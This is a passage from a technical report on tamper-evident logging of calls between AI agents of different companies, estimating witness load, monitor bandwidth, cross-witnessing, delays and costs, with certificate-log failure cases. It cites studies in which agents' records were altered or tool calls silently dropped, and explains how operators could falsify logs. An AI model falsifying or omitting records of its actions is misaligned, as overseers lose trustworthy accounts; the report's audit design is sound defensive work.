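| Google's Parcel Yard 2027h1 | 570 million | 63,693 | 1.2 seconds |
| Rekor v2 | 180 million | 27,328 | 2.8 seconds |
| A Sigsum log | 479,000 | 7,743 | 10.0 seconds |

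If a log finishes one round before it starts the next, a round can't on average take longer than the interval. Google's logs would then come close to Valsorda's one second, and Rekor's cosignatures would take less time than Sigstore feared. But the counters don't show whether a log waits for this particular witness before it publishes. An agent operator would still have to measure the delay with the witnesses it chooses.

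The Sigsum log is at the slow end of the range Dahlberg gave in 2024. Only six of its 7,743 cosignatures covered new entries. The others only updated the timestamp, so that readers could tell they weren't missing newer entries.

About 15% of the witness's replies, 72,480 in all, were conflicts. Three quarters of these went to Google's Coach and Horses test logs, and only four went to Rekor. The counters don't show why. A log that gets a conflict can either send a second request, which adds up to 150 milliseconds at transatlantic distances, or go ahead without that witness for one round.

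### How many logs a witness can serve

The largest log in the table has eight times as many entries as Parcel Yard 2027h1 but needed fewer than half as many cosignatures. A witness's load depends on how many logs it serves and how often they sign:

```
requests per second at a witness =
    number of logs × checkpoints per log per second
```

The number of entries in a log barely affects the workload of its witnesses, because consistency proofs stay short even for very large logs. A log that signs a checkpoint every second sends each witness one request a second, whether it takes ten entries a second or a million.

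Witness operators have to plan for this load. Google runs a staging witness that accepts logs from a list called `log-list-10qps-4klogs.1`. A staging witness is a stable service for testing under realistic conditions. The list's name seems to mean 10 queries per second and 4,000 logs, which would give each log one cosignature every 400 seconds on average. A second list, for 100 queries per second and 40,000 logs, would give the same average. Neither operator defines the names, but IPng's staging witness supports this reading because it accepts both lists and limits requests to 100 per second.

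The 400 seconds are an average for a full list, not a limit for every log. Each log has its own expected request rate. The stated rate for Valsorda's keyserver was 1,440 a day, or one a minute, so 600 such logs would use up 10 requests a second, as would just 12 logs as busy as Parcel Yard. In November 2026 the Geomys witness covered only 52 logs, far fewer than 4,000, but was already receiving 6.4 requests a second.

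An interval of 400 seconds would be too long for most agent logs. An agent that takes a step every 5.5 seconds makes about 73 calls in that time, and its operator could still rewrite all of them.

IPng load-tested its witness with up to 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs. If each log produces one checkpoint a second, that rate covers 600 logs. If 10,000 operators each ran their own log, every witness would have to handle 10,000 requests a second, or each log would have to sign a checkpoint only every 17 seconds to stay within the tested rate. Having the operators submit batch roots to one shared log would help the witnesses far more than faster hardware could, because each witness would then receive only one request a second.

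### The public witness network

The Witness Network keeps public lists of logs, so an operator doesn't have to find witnesses one by one. The operator can ask to join a list by submitting the log's key, a contact address and the expected number of requests. Participating witnesses then add the log automatically. IPng's test witness checks for changes every 3 minutes, and its staging witness checks every 17.

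The witness network isn't ready for agents that must stop when they can't get a cosignature. Google is still preparing its production witness, and IPng has no launch date for its own. Geomys warns that its witness runs the latest development software and is quite likely to have bugs, and although Geomys monitors the service, it doesn't page anyone when the service fails. All three expect to keep their staging witnesses running, but none promises a level of availability.

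Operators that need guarantees can ask Google about a service agreement, or they can set up private witnesses, which Tessera also supports. A group of companies whose agents trade with one another could pay several independent firms to run a private witness pool. The auditors and courts that rely on the log would also have to trust those firms.

### Cross-witnessing

The companies could also act as witnesses themselves. In this arrangement, called cross-witnessing, the manufacturer and the supplier would cosign the checkpoints of each other's logs, using the same protocol as public witnesses.

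Trading partners have a good reason to cosign each other's checkpoints, because each would suffer if the other rewrote its log. Once a manufacturer has cosigned a checkpoint that covers its order for 1,000 parts, the supplier can't get the manufacturer to cosign a later one that changes the order to 10,000. But if only those two companies sign, they can agree to falsify both logs, so the arrangement offers little assurance to a regulator who suspects them of colluding.

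Adding more companies makes collusion harder, but the number of messages can grow quickly. If every operator signs for every other, n operators send n × (n − 1) requests in each round. With a shared pool of w witnesses, they send n × w. In the table, each log is assumed to sign once a second and the pool to have ten witnesses. Each request gets a reply, which doubles the number of messages.

| Arrangement | Requests per second, 10 operators | Requests per second, 1,000 operators | Load on each witness with 1,000 operators |
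|---|---|---|---|
| Every operator signs for every other | 90 | 999,000 | 999 per second |
| Each operator chooses ten others (nine if there are only ten) | 90 | 10,000 | 10 per second |
| Shared pool of ten witnesses | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 per second |
| One shared log for batch roots, with the same pool | 20 | 1,010 | 1 per second |

With ten operators, the first three arrangements generate about the same number of requests, and it is practical for every operator to sign for all the others. With 1,000 operators, signing for everyone means almost a million requests a second. A shared pool of ten witnesses reduces the total by 99%, but each witness still has to answer 1,000 requests a second, more than IPng tested. The pool does save effort, because only ten organisations, instead of 1,000, have to keep a reliable witness online and protect its key.

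When companies keep separate logs, letting each operator choose ten others as witnesses spreads the load best, but it makes auditing harder. An auditor who examines 50 companies might need 50 different sets of witnesses, and would have to judge whether each set is independent. A company could pick ten friendly firms or subsidiaries. An industry body could prevent this by assigning witnesses at random, but it would need to manage replacements when companies leave or change their keys.

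In the last arrangement, the 1,000 operators send one batch root each, and the shared log's server sends ten requests for cosignatures. This arrangement needs the fewest messages and gives auditors one set of witnesses to assess, but if the log stops, no operator can get new entries cosigned until the log recovers or the operator switches to another.

A competitor that witnesses the supplier's log also learns the log's size at every checkpoint, and could delay the supplier's agents by refusing to sign. A quorum of seven out of ten witnesses can still be reached if three refuse. A mix of trading partners and outside witnesses is safer than partners alone or competitors alone, provided that no group with a common interest is large enough to block the quorum or to sign two conflicting histories.

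## Reading the log back and spotting its failures

Batching and tiles reduce the work of writing to a log, but not how much a monitor has to read. Witnesses never look at the entries, so only a monitor can find an order that somebody forged in the manufacturer's name. To do that, it has to read every entry as fast as new ones are added.

### The cost of following a busy log

A monitor that follows 10,000 entries a second at 512 bytes each downloads about 41 megabits per second, or 442 GB a day. An office connection can carry that, but on a 100-megabit line, a monitor that has been off for a day needs almost 17 hours to clear the backlog. For a small company whose agents make 1,000 calls a day, only one in 864,000 of the downloaded entries would be its own. If 1,000 such companies each ran a monitor, the log's operator would have to send 41 gigabits per second, which costs about $8 million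 a year at the cloud price assumed earlier.

Certificate monitors already struggle with far fewer than 10,000 entries a second. On 1 November 2026, Geomys counted 14.5 million new entries a day in its Tuscolo logs, a sixtieth of that rate. In the discussion under Valsorda's *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026), Kurt Roeckx, who was still working through logs from 2025, expected to give up on them for lack of resources. Valsorda considers it a severe problem if a monitor is more than a few hours behind. At 10,000 entries a second, a monitor falls 36 million entries behind for each hour of delay.

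Many website owners leave this work to a monitoring service, which emails them when a certificate for their domain appears in a log. *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) says these services arose because monitoring for oneself is costly and complex. But customers have to trust the service to report every certificate. *SoK* (2023), a survey of systems built on logs, warns that monitors can't guarantee a complete set of certificates, so a fraudulent one may be in a log unnoticed.

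### Smaller extracts

*The names tiles Static CT API extension* (Valsorda, 2025) explains that a large share of the people who download certificate logs seem to want only the domain names. Valsorda therefore added "names tiles", compressed files that hold the names and the time of logging but leave out the rest of each certificate. They are more than 20 times smaller than the compressed entry files. Tuscolo and Let's Encrypt's Sunlight logs began serving them in August 2025.

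An agent log could offer a similar extract. If the extract used 24 bytes per entry to record the two companies, the tool and the time, a monitor would download 21 GB a day instead of 442 GB. The monitor could then fetch the full records that looked relevant.

The weakness is that names tiles are not part of the Merkle tree. Seo Suchan objected in the same discussion that a log could leave out any name, and that website owners might rely on the tiles to find forgeries. Suchan wanted the tree to commit to them. Valsorda replied that the intended readers don't check anything, and that a log could serve correct tiles to careful monitors and false ones to everyone else.

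Suchan's proposal seems better for agent records. If the log's operator adds the hash of each extract to the tree, every reader can check that they have the same extract as everyone else. A full monitor can rebuild the extract from the entries and expose any omission. This protects only readers who check the hash, but a company looking for forged orders has good reason to check.

### When nobody verifies

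Valsorda proposed "names tiles" after reviewing two new programs for reading certificate logs. Neither program verified the signatures on checkpoints or checked that the entries were in the tree. One had also switched off the check that it was connected to the right server.

A verifiable log gives readers who use such software no more protection than an ordinary website. Its operator can send them altered entries, and they won't notice that the entries don't match the signed root. Witnesses can't help, and neither can a careful monitor elsewhere, because the operator can send the monitor the correct files.

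Failing to check receipts can also leave an operator with invalid ones. Feisty Duck's *Sabre CT log issued invalid SCTs* reports that Sectigo's Sabre log returned promises with invalid signatures, and some certificate authorities put them into live certificates without checking them. An agent operator that stores receipts unchecked might discover the invalid signatures only years later, in a dispute.

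According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, people often forget one or more checks because they assume the log is already verified. It is therefore safer if the standard software verifies by default. Valsorda named the function that reads names tiles `UnauthenticatedTrimmedEntries` so that programmers can't overlook what it leaves out. Operators could also test their reading software on a log with a deliberately bad signature or wrong root, and confirm that the software rejects it.

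### Finding a company's own calls

A company that only wants to prove its own calls doesn't need to read the log. It can keep the inclusion proof and cosigned checkpoint it received when it logged each call, as Sigstore advises for software signatures. But it can't use these receipts to find out what somebody else logged in its name.

For that, the company needs a search index that can't silently leave entries out. transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* compares its design to the index at the back of a book. docs.rs' *siglog 0.1.0*, the documentation for a log program with such an index, describes how to build one. For agent records, it would work like this:

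1. The indexer reads every entry and extracts the search terms, for example the names of both companies and the date.
2. It keeps a list of entry numbers for each term.
3. It arranges the terms in a second Merkle tree and publishes the root.
4. A company looks up its name and receives its list, with a proof that connects the list to the root.

In an earlier Google design, the hash of a term determines which of 2^256 places it occupies. Almost all of them are empty, so a computer can still calculate the root. Because each term has only one place, the indexer can't keep a short list of entries for the manufacturer and a full one for an auditor under the same root. A proof that the place is empty shows that the index has no entries for that term.

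The proof doesn't show that the indexer extracted the terms correctly. To check that, somebody has to read the whole log, rebuild the index and compare the roots. A few full monitors can do this for everyone, as long as all readers see the same index root. Witnesses can ensure that, or the operator can put the root into the log.

For 1,000 calls in a day, the list of positions is about 8 KB. Even if every call is in a different entry file, the files and the tiles needed to check them total about 150 MB, 1/3,000 the size of the whole log.

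Such indexes aren't ready for this load. transparency.dev describes its index as experimental, and the prototype keeps it in memory. With two company names per call, the lists of positions alone would grow by 14 GB a day. Sigstore plans a verifiable replacement for the search index it removed from Rekor. An index also needs names to search for, so it doesn't work if the log holds only digests.

### Matching two companies' records of one call

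When one company's agent calls another's, the best check on either company's log is the other company's log. In *Hearsay*, the best AI model detected only about half of the alterations when it read only the agents' records. *Hearsay* then used rules fixed in advance to compare the records with a ledger that the agent's software couldn't edit. This exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

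*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) removed tool calls from the records of 48 agent runs. The shortened records were still well formed, and repeated runs of the same task still agreed perfectly. Comparing the shortened records with a second record, written as each tool finished, revealed the missing calls in all 48 runs.

The two companies need a way to tell which entries describe the same call. Matching calls by content isn't enough, because an agent may have a good reason to make an identical call twice. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) tested content matching on 30 cases in which agents did harm while recovering from an error. Content matching would have recognised every harmful call in only 14 to 18 of them. It would also have flagged necessary calls in 30 cases, for example when an agent had emptied a shopping cart and needed to add the same product again.

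A workable procedure is therefore:

1. The manufacturer's software gives the call a random identifier and sends it with the request and the salt.
2. Both companies log the identifier with digests of the request and the response.
3. Each company regularly looks for the other's entry under that identifier and compares the digests.
4. If the entry is still missing at an agreed deadline, the software raises an alarm at both companies.

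| Result | Innocent explanation | Possible misconduct | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both entries, same digests | Normal | Both companies agreed on a false record | None, unless an auditor has outside evidence |
| Both entries, different digests | The companies serialised the message differently | One company changed the terms | Compare the payloads and the signed request |
| One entry missing | The request got lost or a queue dropped the event | One company is hiding the call | Ask for the receipt, then search the payload store |

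A missing entry doesn't show who is at fault. Zhao constructs a case in which a mail gateway recorded four emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log recorded three. The agent might have bypassed its log, the log might have dropped an entry, or a person might have used the account. Without another record, an auditor can't tell which happened.

US stock markets already match records this way. Brokers and exchanges report their orders to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, and an order that passes between two firms carries a shared identifier. In an example from the CAT NMS Plan's *Error Correction Overview* (2019), one broker reports the identifier as `AO223-001` and the other as `AO223`. The system sends both brokers an error because it can't link their records. Once the first broker corrects its identifier, the errors clear for both. Firms have until 8 a.m. on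 the third trading day after the event to make corrections.

This database is larger than the economy workload. According to an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in the Federal Register (2026), it handled 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 4.9 million a second, with cloud fees of $135 million, less than a dollar per million events. But it doesn't have to link all of them, and to save money, regulators have relaxed the deadline for linking orders. It is also an ordinary database whose operator everybody has to trust.

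The CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Transaction Known Issues List* includes linkage errors that remain unresolved when one firm sends an order after hours and the receiving firm dates its record to the next day. To avoid similar errors, companies that run agents should match calls by identifier, using the time only as a hint.

The deadline has to allow for ordinary delays. Batching and cosigning take a few seconds, but Valsorda's availability target for Sunlight allows 50 minutes of downtime a week. An hour is a sensible deadline for most calls, but a company could query a missing payment after a minute. If accidental faults left 0.01% of calls unmatched, a platform making 10,000 calls a second would get 86,400 alarms a day. The software should therefore group alarms by partner and by cause.

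### A diagnostic list for a busy log

| Problem | Usual cause | Visible sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches take longer than the interval | Slow storage or duplicate checks | Checkpoints arrive late and submitters wait longer | Move slow work out of the batch step or split the log |
| Refused submissions | A full pool or too little capacity | More "try again later" replies, such as HTTP 503 | Retry after increasing waits and add capacity |
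| Events dropped in the agent's queue | A full queue, a crash or faulty agent software | Gaps in event numbers, or partner entries without a match | Number events before queueing, save the queue to disk, and hold back risky actions when it is full |
| A fork after a restored backup | The server continued from an old checkpoint | A witness reports a larger size than the log's, or two roots exist for one size | Stop signing and recover the missing tiles; open a new log if the fork is already signed |
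| A reused key | Somebody copied the settings of a live log to a test log | Unrelated checkpoints carry valid signatures from one key | Retire the key and give every log its own |
| A corrupted hash | A memory or disk error | A monitor's recomputed root differs from the signed one | Close the log and open a new one; recompute roots before signing |
| A lost quorum | Witnesses are offline or refuse to sign | The log grows, but new checkpoints lack cosignatures | Queue entries, hold back risky actions and find out why witnesses refuse |
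| A missing payload | A failed write, early deletion or a refusal to disclose | The entry verifies, but the payload store returns nothing | Restore a copy from the partner or a backup and check its digest |

Certificate logs have had most of these problems. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He estimates that three changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures: sending a receipt only after storing the new checkpoint, keeping the data in tiles instead of a database, and using software that guards against configuration mistakes.

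#### Overload and lost entries

While building Azul, its tiled-log software, Cloudflare found that batches due to start every second were often several seconds late. A single process handled both the batches and every submission, and it managed only 20 to 30 entries a second. Cloudflare raised this to over 500 a second by adding a layer that groups submissions before they reach the process.

In March 2026, Sectigo's Elephant2026h1 log returned bursts of 503 errors. *Elephant2026h1 outage yesterday (2026-03-24)* (Stradling, 2026) reports that the servers behind the log were running at full capacity and that one crashed. Retrying immediately makes such an overload worse. *Temporary outage of Google CT Logs*, a report on a 2018 incident, found that steady users whose software waited longer after each refusal fared better than others.

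A log's size alone can be a risk. In *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), DigiCert recommended closing a log that had reached 1.25 billion entries, because it had tested the software only up to a billion. An agent log taking 10,000 entries a second would reach 1.25 billion in about 35 hours.

Lost entries are harder to notice than refused ones. In six of Ayer's 23 cases, a log issued a promise to include a certificate but never included it. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) notes that monitors miss such an omission unless they know about the promise. Events can also disappear before they reach a log. *Hearsay* found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls at once, the software rejected them without recording the calls or the rejection. A separate record of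 the model's replies revealed the missing calls, which numbering the events in the agent's own record would not have done.

#### Forks and damaged hashes

Suppose witnesses have cosigned a log at 1,000,000 entries, and a restored backup takes it back to 900,000. At the next request, the witnesses will report the larger size. If the server hasn't signed anything new, the operator can copy the missing tiles from a cache or mirror and continue. If the server has signed a different entry as number 900,001, no repair can reconcile the two histories.

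In 2016 an operator used a live log's key for a test log, which led to inconsistent signed checkpoints. Ayer lists a log that failed the same way in 2017 after a botched recovery. In 2020 another operator connected a test log to a live log's coordination database. Sunlight's compare-and-swap database detects reused keys and second writers, and Ayer thinks all log software should have such a safeguard.

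A single wrong bit can also end a log. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor computed a root for the first 65,569,149 entries of DigiCert's Yeti 2022 log, and it didn't match the signed root. agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how he traced the error to entry 65,562,066. He flipped the bits of that entry's correct hash one at a time until he found the version that was in the tree.

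DigiCert couldn't repair the log. Finding an entry that matched the wrong hash would have required breaking SHA-256, and signing a corrected root for the same log size would have created a fork. An operator can catch most such errors before signing by computing each batch twice, ideally on separate machines.

#### Missing data and missed alarms

Damage outside the tree is often repairable. In April 2026, a monitor operator told Sectigo that requests for one range of 256 entries in Elephant2026h1 kept failing. Stradling (2026), in *Elephant2026h1 index corruption and repair*, traced this to a corrupted database index, which took almost 23 hours to rebuild. The new index showed corruption within two weeks, and the errors stopped only after Sectigo moved the log to another machine. Nobody had requested the 256 entries in the six days after the outage that probably caused the damage. Monitors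 mostly fetch new files, so operators of agent logs should reread old ones regularly.

Cloudflare's Raio logs had both kinds of damage in 2025. *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* (Valenta, 2025) reports that two successive storage errors left one log without some of its tiles, and Cloudflare had to replace the log. In August, entries in the Raio logs referred to issuers' certificates that Cloudflare had failed to store. Ayer's monitor got stuck on these entries and built up a large backlog. Cloudflare uploaded the missing files the same day, and the monitor could continue. A missing payload could be restored in the same way, because anyone with the logged digest can check that the restored copy is genuine.

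Cloudflare's own monitor recorded the missing tiles after 47 minutes but didn't send an alert. The company learned of the problem from outsiders almost 27 hours after it began. Outsiders also reported the Yeti failure and both Elephant problems, so an agent log that only its operator reads could stay broken for a long time.

Too many alarms can be as harmful as too few, because people stop taking them seriously if they are often false. When Valsorda took an expired log offline in January 2026, Ayer warned that monitors would raise alarms because Chrome still listed the log as usable. Such alarms are supposed to mean that a monitor may be missing certificates. Valsorda put the log back online. The discussion also revealed that the log had stopped issuing checkpoints a week earlier, and apparently no monitor had raised an alarm about that.

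Readers of a log often can't tell an accident from an attempt to deceive them. *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* explains that Chrome therefore treats nearly every incident as if it were deliberate, and that it requires promises from several logs so that losing one isn't a disaster. Agent operators can get similar protection by submitting each batch root to two independently run logs. If one log has to close, they can still use the other to prove the events.

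## Working out the cost and delay of cross-witnessing every inter-agent call

The measurements so far are enough to estimate the cost and delay of logging and witnessing every inter-agent call. The estimate assumes that both companies record each call and send their batch roots to a shared log, and that a pool of ten witnesses, some of them trading partners and some outside firms, cosigns the log's checkpoints. This costs about $3 per million calls, which is tiny next to the cost of the models. Delay is the bigger problem, at least if every call has to wait for the witnesses.

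### Four points at which a call can go ahead

Suppose the manufacturer's agent orders 1,000 parts. The supplier's software can hold the order until its record has reached one of four points:

1. Local record: the supplier has saved the record on its own machine.
2. Promise: the log's server has signed a promise to include the record.
3. Inclusion: the record lies under a signed checkpoint.
4. Quorum: enough witnesses have cosigned that checkpoint.

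A local record takes about 0.00005 seconds in *Agent Flight Recorder*. The other delays add up from these parts:

```
round trip between the supplier and the log     0.05 s  (assumed)
average wait in the log's one-second batch      0.5 s
writing the tiles and signing the checkpoint    0.2 s   (implied by Sunlight's average)
collecting a quorum of cosignatures             0.5 s   (Valsorda's allowance)
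```

If a supplier sends the log only a batch root every ten seconds, each action waits another five seconds on average for the supplier's batch to fill. The compromise window in the table runs from the supplier's action until the quorum has cosigned, because until then the supplier and the log's operator could still agree on a different history.

| The supplier acts after | Delay, each record logged directly | Window | Delay, ten-second batch roots | Window |
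|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local record | 0.00005 s | 1.25 s | 0.00005 s | 6.25 s |
| Promise | 0.05 s | 1.2 s | 5.05 s | 1.2 s |
| Inclusion | 0.75 s | 0.5 s | 5.75 s | 0.5 s |
| Quorum | 1.25 s | None | 6.25 s | None |

These are averages. A record that just misses a batch waits 1.75 seconds for a quorum if the supplier logs it directly, and 11.75 seconds with batch roots.

The window lengths also hold only when everything works. Nothing forces the supplier to ever submit a local record. *Agent Flight Recorder* lets actions proceed when its blockchain is unavailable, so the window stays open until the connection returns.

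A promise lets the log's operator add a record later, up to 24 hours later in the old certificate logs. The log still has capacity limits. When merge delays grew on two busy certificate logs, Katerbarg (2025) announced a limit of 125 submissions a second to avoid missing the merge deadline, in *Stricter rate limits enabled on Sabre and Mammoth log shards*. The firm workload of 100 calls a second already produces 200 records a second when both sides log.

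Waiting for a quorum protects only the request. The supplier can't log the result until it has acted, so the record of the result still goes unwitnessed for a time. If every call waited, each company would also need separate records for the request and the result. If a call goes ahead on a local record instead, one digest can cover both.

Inclusion can be faster than the table assumes. In January 2026, a test log run by Geomys closed about five batches a second, and 6.4 million submissions waited 0.22 seconds on average. The slowest 1% took at least 0.38 seconds. The load was light, at about nine submissions a second. Faster batches help less when the log needs a witness quorum, because at that rate its server would have to contact every witness five times a second. Valsorda keeps a one-second interval between checkpoints in his keyserver to limit the load on witnesses, although he turned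 off batching for new entries.

### How long agents already wait

Whether 1.25 seconds matters depends on how long the rest of the work takes. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median model response took 5.7 seconds and the median tool call 0.3 seconds. The averages were much higher, at 13.2 and 18.4 seconds, because a few builds and tests ran for a long time. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of the total but 85% of all tool time.

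Calls to other companies are slower than the typical local command. *SAGA* (2026), a study of scheduling agents' work on graphics processors, reports a median of 0.85 seconds for web and API calls (requests to other software over the internet). The slowest 5% take at least 4.5 seconds, and the slowest 1% take at least 45 seconds. Calls to other agents take longer still. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), which measured coding agents in containers, a call that handed work to a sub-agent averaged about 18 seconds.

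In the next table, one step consists of a median model response of 5.7 seconds and a median web call of 0.85 seconds, for a total of 6.55 seconds. Ten such steps in a row take 65.5 seconds without logging.

| Each call waits for | Added to one call | Added to ten calls in a row | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local record | 0.00005 s | 0.0005 s | Under 0.001% |
| Promise | 0.05 s | 0.5 s | 0.8% |
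| Inclusion, logged directly | 0.75 s | 7.5 s | 11% |
| Quorum, logged directly | 1.25 s | 12.5 s | 19% |
| Quorum, ten-second batch roots | 6.25 s | 62.5 s | 95% |

A 19% increase is noticeable but bearable for an agent that works unattended. Agents already lose similar amounts of time elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex tool calls took an average of 1.11 seconds longer than the commands themselves, and they suspect that much of the excess was time spent waiting for approval. But half of those calls lost at most 0.13 seconds, whereas a quorum would delay every call.

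With ten-second batch roots, agents would take almost twice as long. The longest wait for a single call would be 11.75 seconds, and Sigstore's developers expected a ten-second wait to break their existing clients. If each company's agent passes the task to the next, the first caller's wait includes all the others, and its software may time out before the last agent has started.

The wait matters much more for some agents than for others. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), the model accounted for 71–98% of running time across a set of benchmarks. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten applications and found that tools and other components took up most of the running time in five of them. Experiments took up 90% of an automated research agent's time, so an extra second per call would barely slow it. The delay would most affect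 agents that make many short calls.

Faster models would make the relative delay larger. If a response took 0.57 seconds instead of 5.7, a step would take 1.42 seconds, and a wait of 1.25 seconds would lengthen it by 88%. Shorter log batches can reduce the wait, but messages to witnesses on other continents will still take over a tenth of a second.

### The three workloads with both sides' records

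The table counts every call in the three reference workloads as an inter-agent call. This overstates the load, since many tool calls, such as a coding agent's file operations, never leave the company. The table also assumes that each side produces one record per call and that 10, 1,000 or 100,000 companies share the work.

| | One firm | One large platform | A whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per second | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
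| Records per second | 200 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Logs needed if each record is an entry | 1 | 2 to 4 | 200 to 400 |
| Shared-log entries per second with ten-second batch roots | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Six months of 32-byte hashes | 101 GB | 10 TB | 1.0 PB |
| Six months of 512-byte records | 1.6 TB | 161 TB | 16.1 PB |
| Six months of full 8 KB events | 25 TB | 2.5 PB | 252 PB |

The range of 200 to 400 logs comes from the two speeds Google reports for Tessera, 10,000 entries a second on local storage and 5,000 on its cloud. The machines would be fairly cheap. At the prices assumed earlier, logging a billion digests without their payloads costs about $90, so a year's 63 trillion records would cost $5.7 million. Each witness would receive 200 to 400 requests a second, within the rate IPng tested. The difficulty is finding enough organisations to run hundreds of logs reliably. If each log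 needed $1 million a year in staff, the total staff cost would be $200–400 million a year.

Batch roots reduce the total to 10,000 entries a second, which a single fast log can handle. An average company produces 20 records a second, so each ten-second batch holds 200. A proof then needs 8 hashes to reach the batch root and, once the shared log has run for six months, another 38 to reach that log's root, or 1,472 bytes altogether. Batching reduces the number of logs needed, but a company that has to wait for its batch root gets a quorum five seconds later on average.

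### What the whole arrangement would cost

The cost estimate covers the economy workload with ten-second batch roots. It uses the storage, writing, computing and traffic prices assumed earlier and keeps everything for six months. It also makes these assumptions:

- Companies submit each root to two independently run logs, in case one has to close.
- Readers require seven of ten cosignatures, at 2,420 bytes each.
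- Each partner keeps a copy of the other's 512-byte record and the 8 hashes that link it to its batch root.
- Staff cost $1 million a year for each shared log and $100,000 for each witness. No public price exists for either service.
- One hundred monitors read everything in both shared logs.

| Item | Amount | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full events | 252 PB | $69.6 million |
| Records with digests | 16.1 PB | $4.5 million |
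| Hashes of each batch | 1.0 PB | $0.3 million |
| Copies of the partner's records, with 8 hashes each | 24 PB stored, 48 PB sent a year | $9.1 million |
| Saving each batch as two files | 631 billion writes a year | $3.2 million |
| Machines for two shared logs, and their receipts | An 18 KB receipt per batch from each log | $2.2 million |
| Staff for two logs and ten witnesses | | $3.0 million |
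| Monitors' downloads | 12.6 PB a year | $0.6 million |
| Total | | $92.5 million |

This comes to $2.93 per million calls, at 31.5 trillion calls a year. Three quarters of it pays for the events themselves, many of which companies would keep anyway to find faults or satisfy regulators. The remaining $23 million a year is about 73 cents per million calls.

Witnessing costs very little beyond salaries, because each witness answers only one request a second from each shared log. The cost per call is higher if few companies share those salaries. A platform that paid for both logs and all ten witnesses alone would spend about $12 per million calls. A single firm making 100 calls a second would spend $950 per million, or about a tenth of a cent per call.

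The models cost far more. At list prices, the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded cost $40,400 for 432,510 tool calls, or about 9 cents per call. Cheaper models reduce this considerably. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cloud administration task in which the model chooses a tool ten times costs between $0.06 with Gemini 3 Flash and $1.00 with Claude Opus 4.5, or 0.6 to 10 cents per choice.

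Logging and witnessing would therefore add about 0.003% to the cost of a 9-cent call and 0.05% to that of a 0.6-cent call. Even the firm paying for everything alone would add about 1% to the cost of its 9-cent calls. The true shares are lower because tools also cost money. In the research agent that Chang and colleagues studied, rented computers for running experiments made up over 99% of the cost of a request.

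At 9 cents per call, model use for the economy workload would cost almost $3 trillion a year, so a workload that large will probably arise only if calls become much cheaper. If calls cost a thousandth as much and storage prices stayed the same, logging would add about 3% to the cost of the calls.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Where one log isn't enough, the cost includes staff for extra logs, each taking 10,000 entries a second.

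| Change | Shared-log entries per second | Average wait for a quorum | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 6.25 s | $92 million |
| Events of 80 KB instead of 8 KB | 10,000 | 6.25 s | $719 million |
| Batch roots every second instead of every ten | 100,000 | 1.75 s | $163 million |
| 1 million companies instead of 100,000 | 100,000 | 6.25 s | $163 million |
| A quorum of three instead of seven | 10,000 | About 6.25 s | $91 million |

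Larger events raise the cost most, but the total is still only $23 per million calls. They don't affect the shared log, which receives the same roots regardless of event size. A smaller quorum saves about $1 million in stored signatures, but that is a poor reason to choose it, because a quorum of three out of ten doesn't prevent a split view.

The number of companies is the assumption that breaks the calculation first. The load on the shared log depends on only two numbers:

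```
shared-log entries per second = number of companies / batch interval in seconds
```

With 100,000 companies each submitting a root every ten seconds, the log already runs at the highest speed Google reports for Tessera. Doubling the number of companies or halving the interval would require a second log. Ten million companies would submit a million roots a second, with an average of only two records per batch. Batching would then cut the number of entries only by half, and the system would still need 100 to 200 logs.

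Ten million operators is a realistic number if every small business, or every person with an agent, counts as a separate one. Companies that host agents could reduce the load by combining their customers' batches into one. Each event would then wait for another batch to close, and customers would need to check that their host had included their records. A longer interval would also reduce the load, but it would widen the window for every call.

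The cost of reading is almost as sensitive. One monitor downloads about 63 TB a year from each shared log, which costs the log's operator $3,150. If all 100,000 companies ran full monitors, each operator would pay $315 million a year per log for traffic, several times the cost of everything else. Rate limits would save bandwidth, but monitors would fall behind, as they did with the old certificate logs. Le Bihan (2025) reported in *Rate Limiting Issues with DigiCert CT Logs* that DigiCert's limit was barely enough to follow a log growing by about 45 entries a second. At 10,000 entries a second, each monitor would have to download 39 files a second to keep up. Most companies would have to rely on a verifiable index or a shared monitor.

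### Waiting only before irreversible actions

Since the cost is low and the delay isn't, a sensible rule is to record every call but wait for cosignatures only when a mistake would be hard to undo. It could work like this:

1. The supplier's software puts each incoming call into one of two groups before acting on it.
2. If the action is easy to reverse, the supplier acts after a local record and includes the record in its next ten-second batch.
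3. If the action is irreversible, such as a payment or the deletion of the only copy of a file, the supplier adds the record to its current batch, closes the batch early and submits the root.
4. It acts when the shared log returns a checkpoint with seven cosignatures.
5. It logs the result in the next batch.

Closing the batch early removes the five-second average wait for the batch to fill, so the supplier waits about 1.25 seconds. If only the last of ten calls is irreversible, the task takes 2% longer instead of 95%. The early root also covers every other record in the open batch, including any recent reads and messages that led to the payment, so the supplier can't rewrite those afterwards either.

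The manufacturer doesn't have to close its own batch early, as long as the supplier's record contains a digest of the manufacturer's signed request. If 1% of calls are irreversible, as assumed earlier for payments, deletions and delegations, suppliers submit up to 10,000 extra roots a second. At that rate, the shared log's load doubles to 20,000 roots a second. Handling that load takes two to four logs and adds about $8 million a year to the cost.

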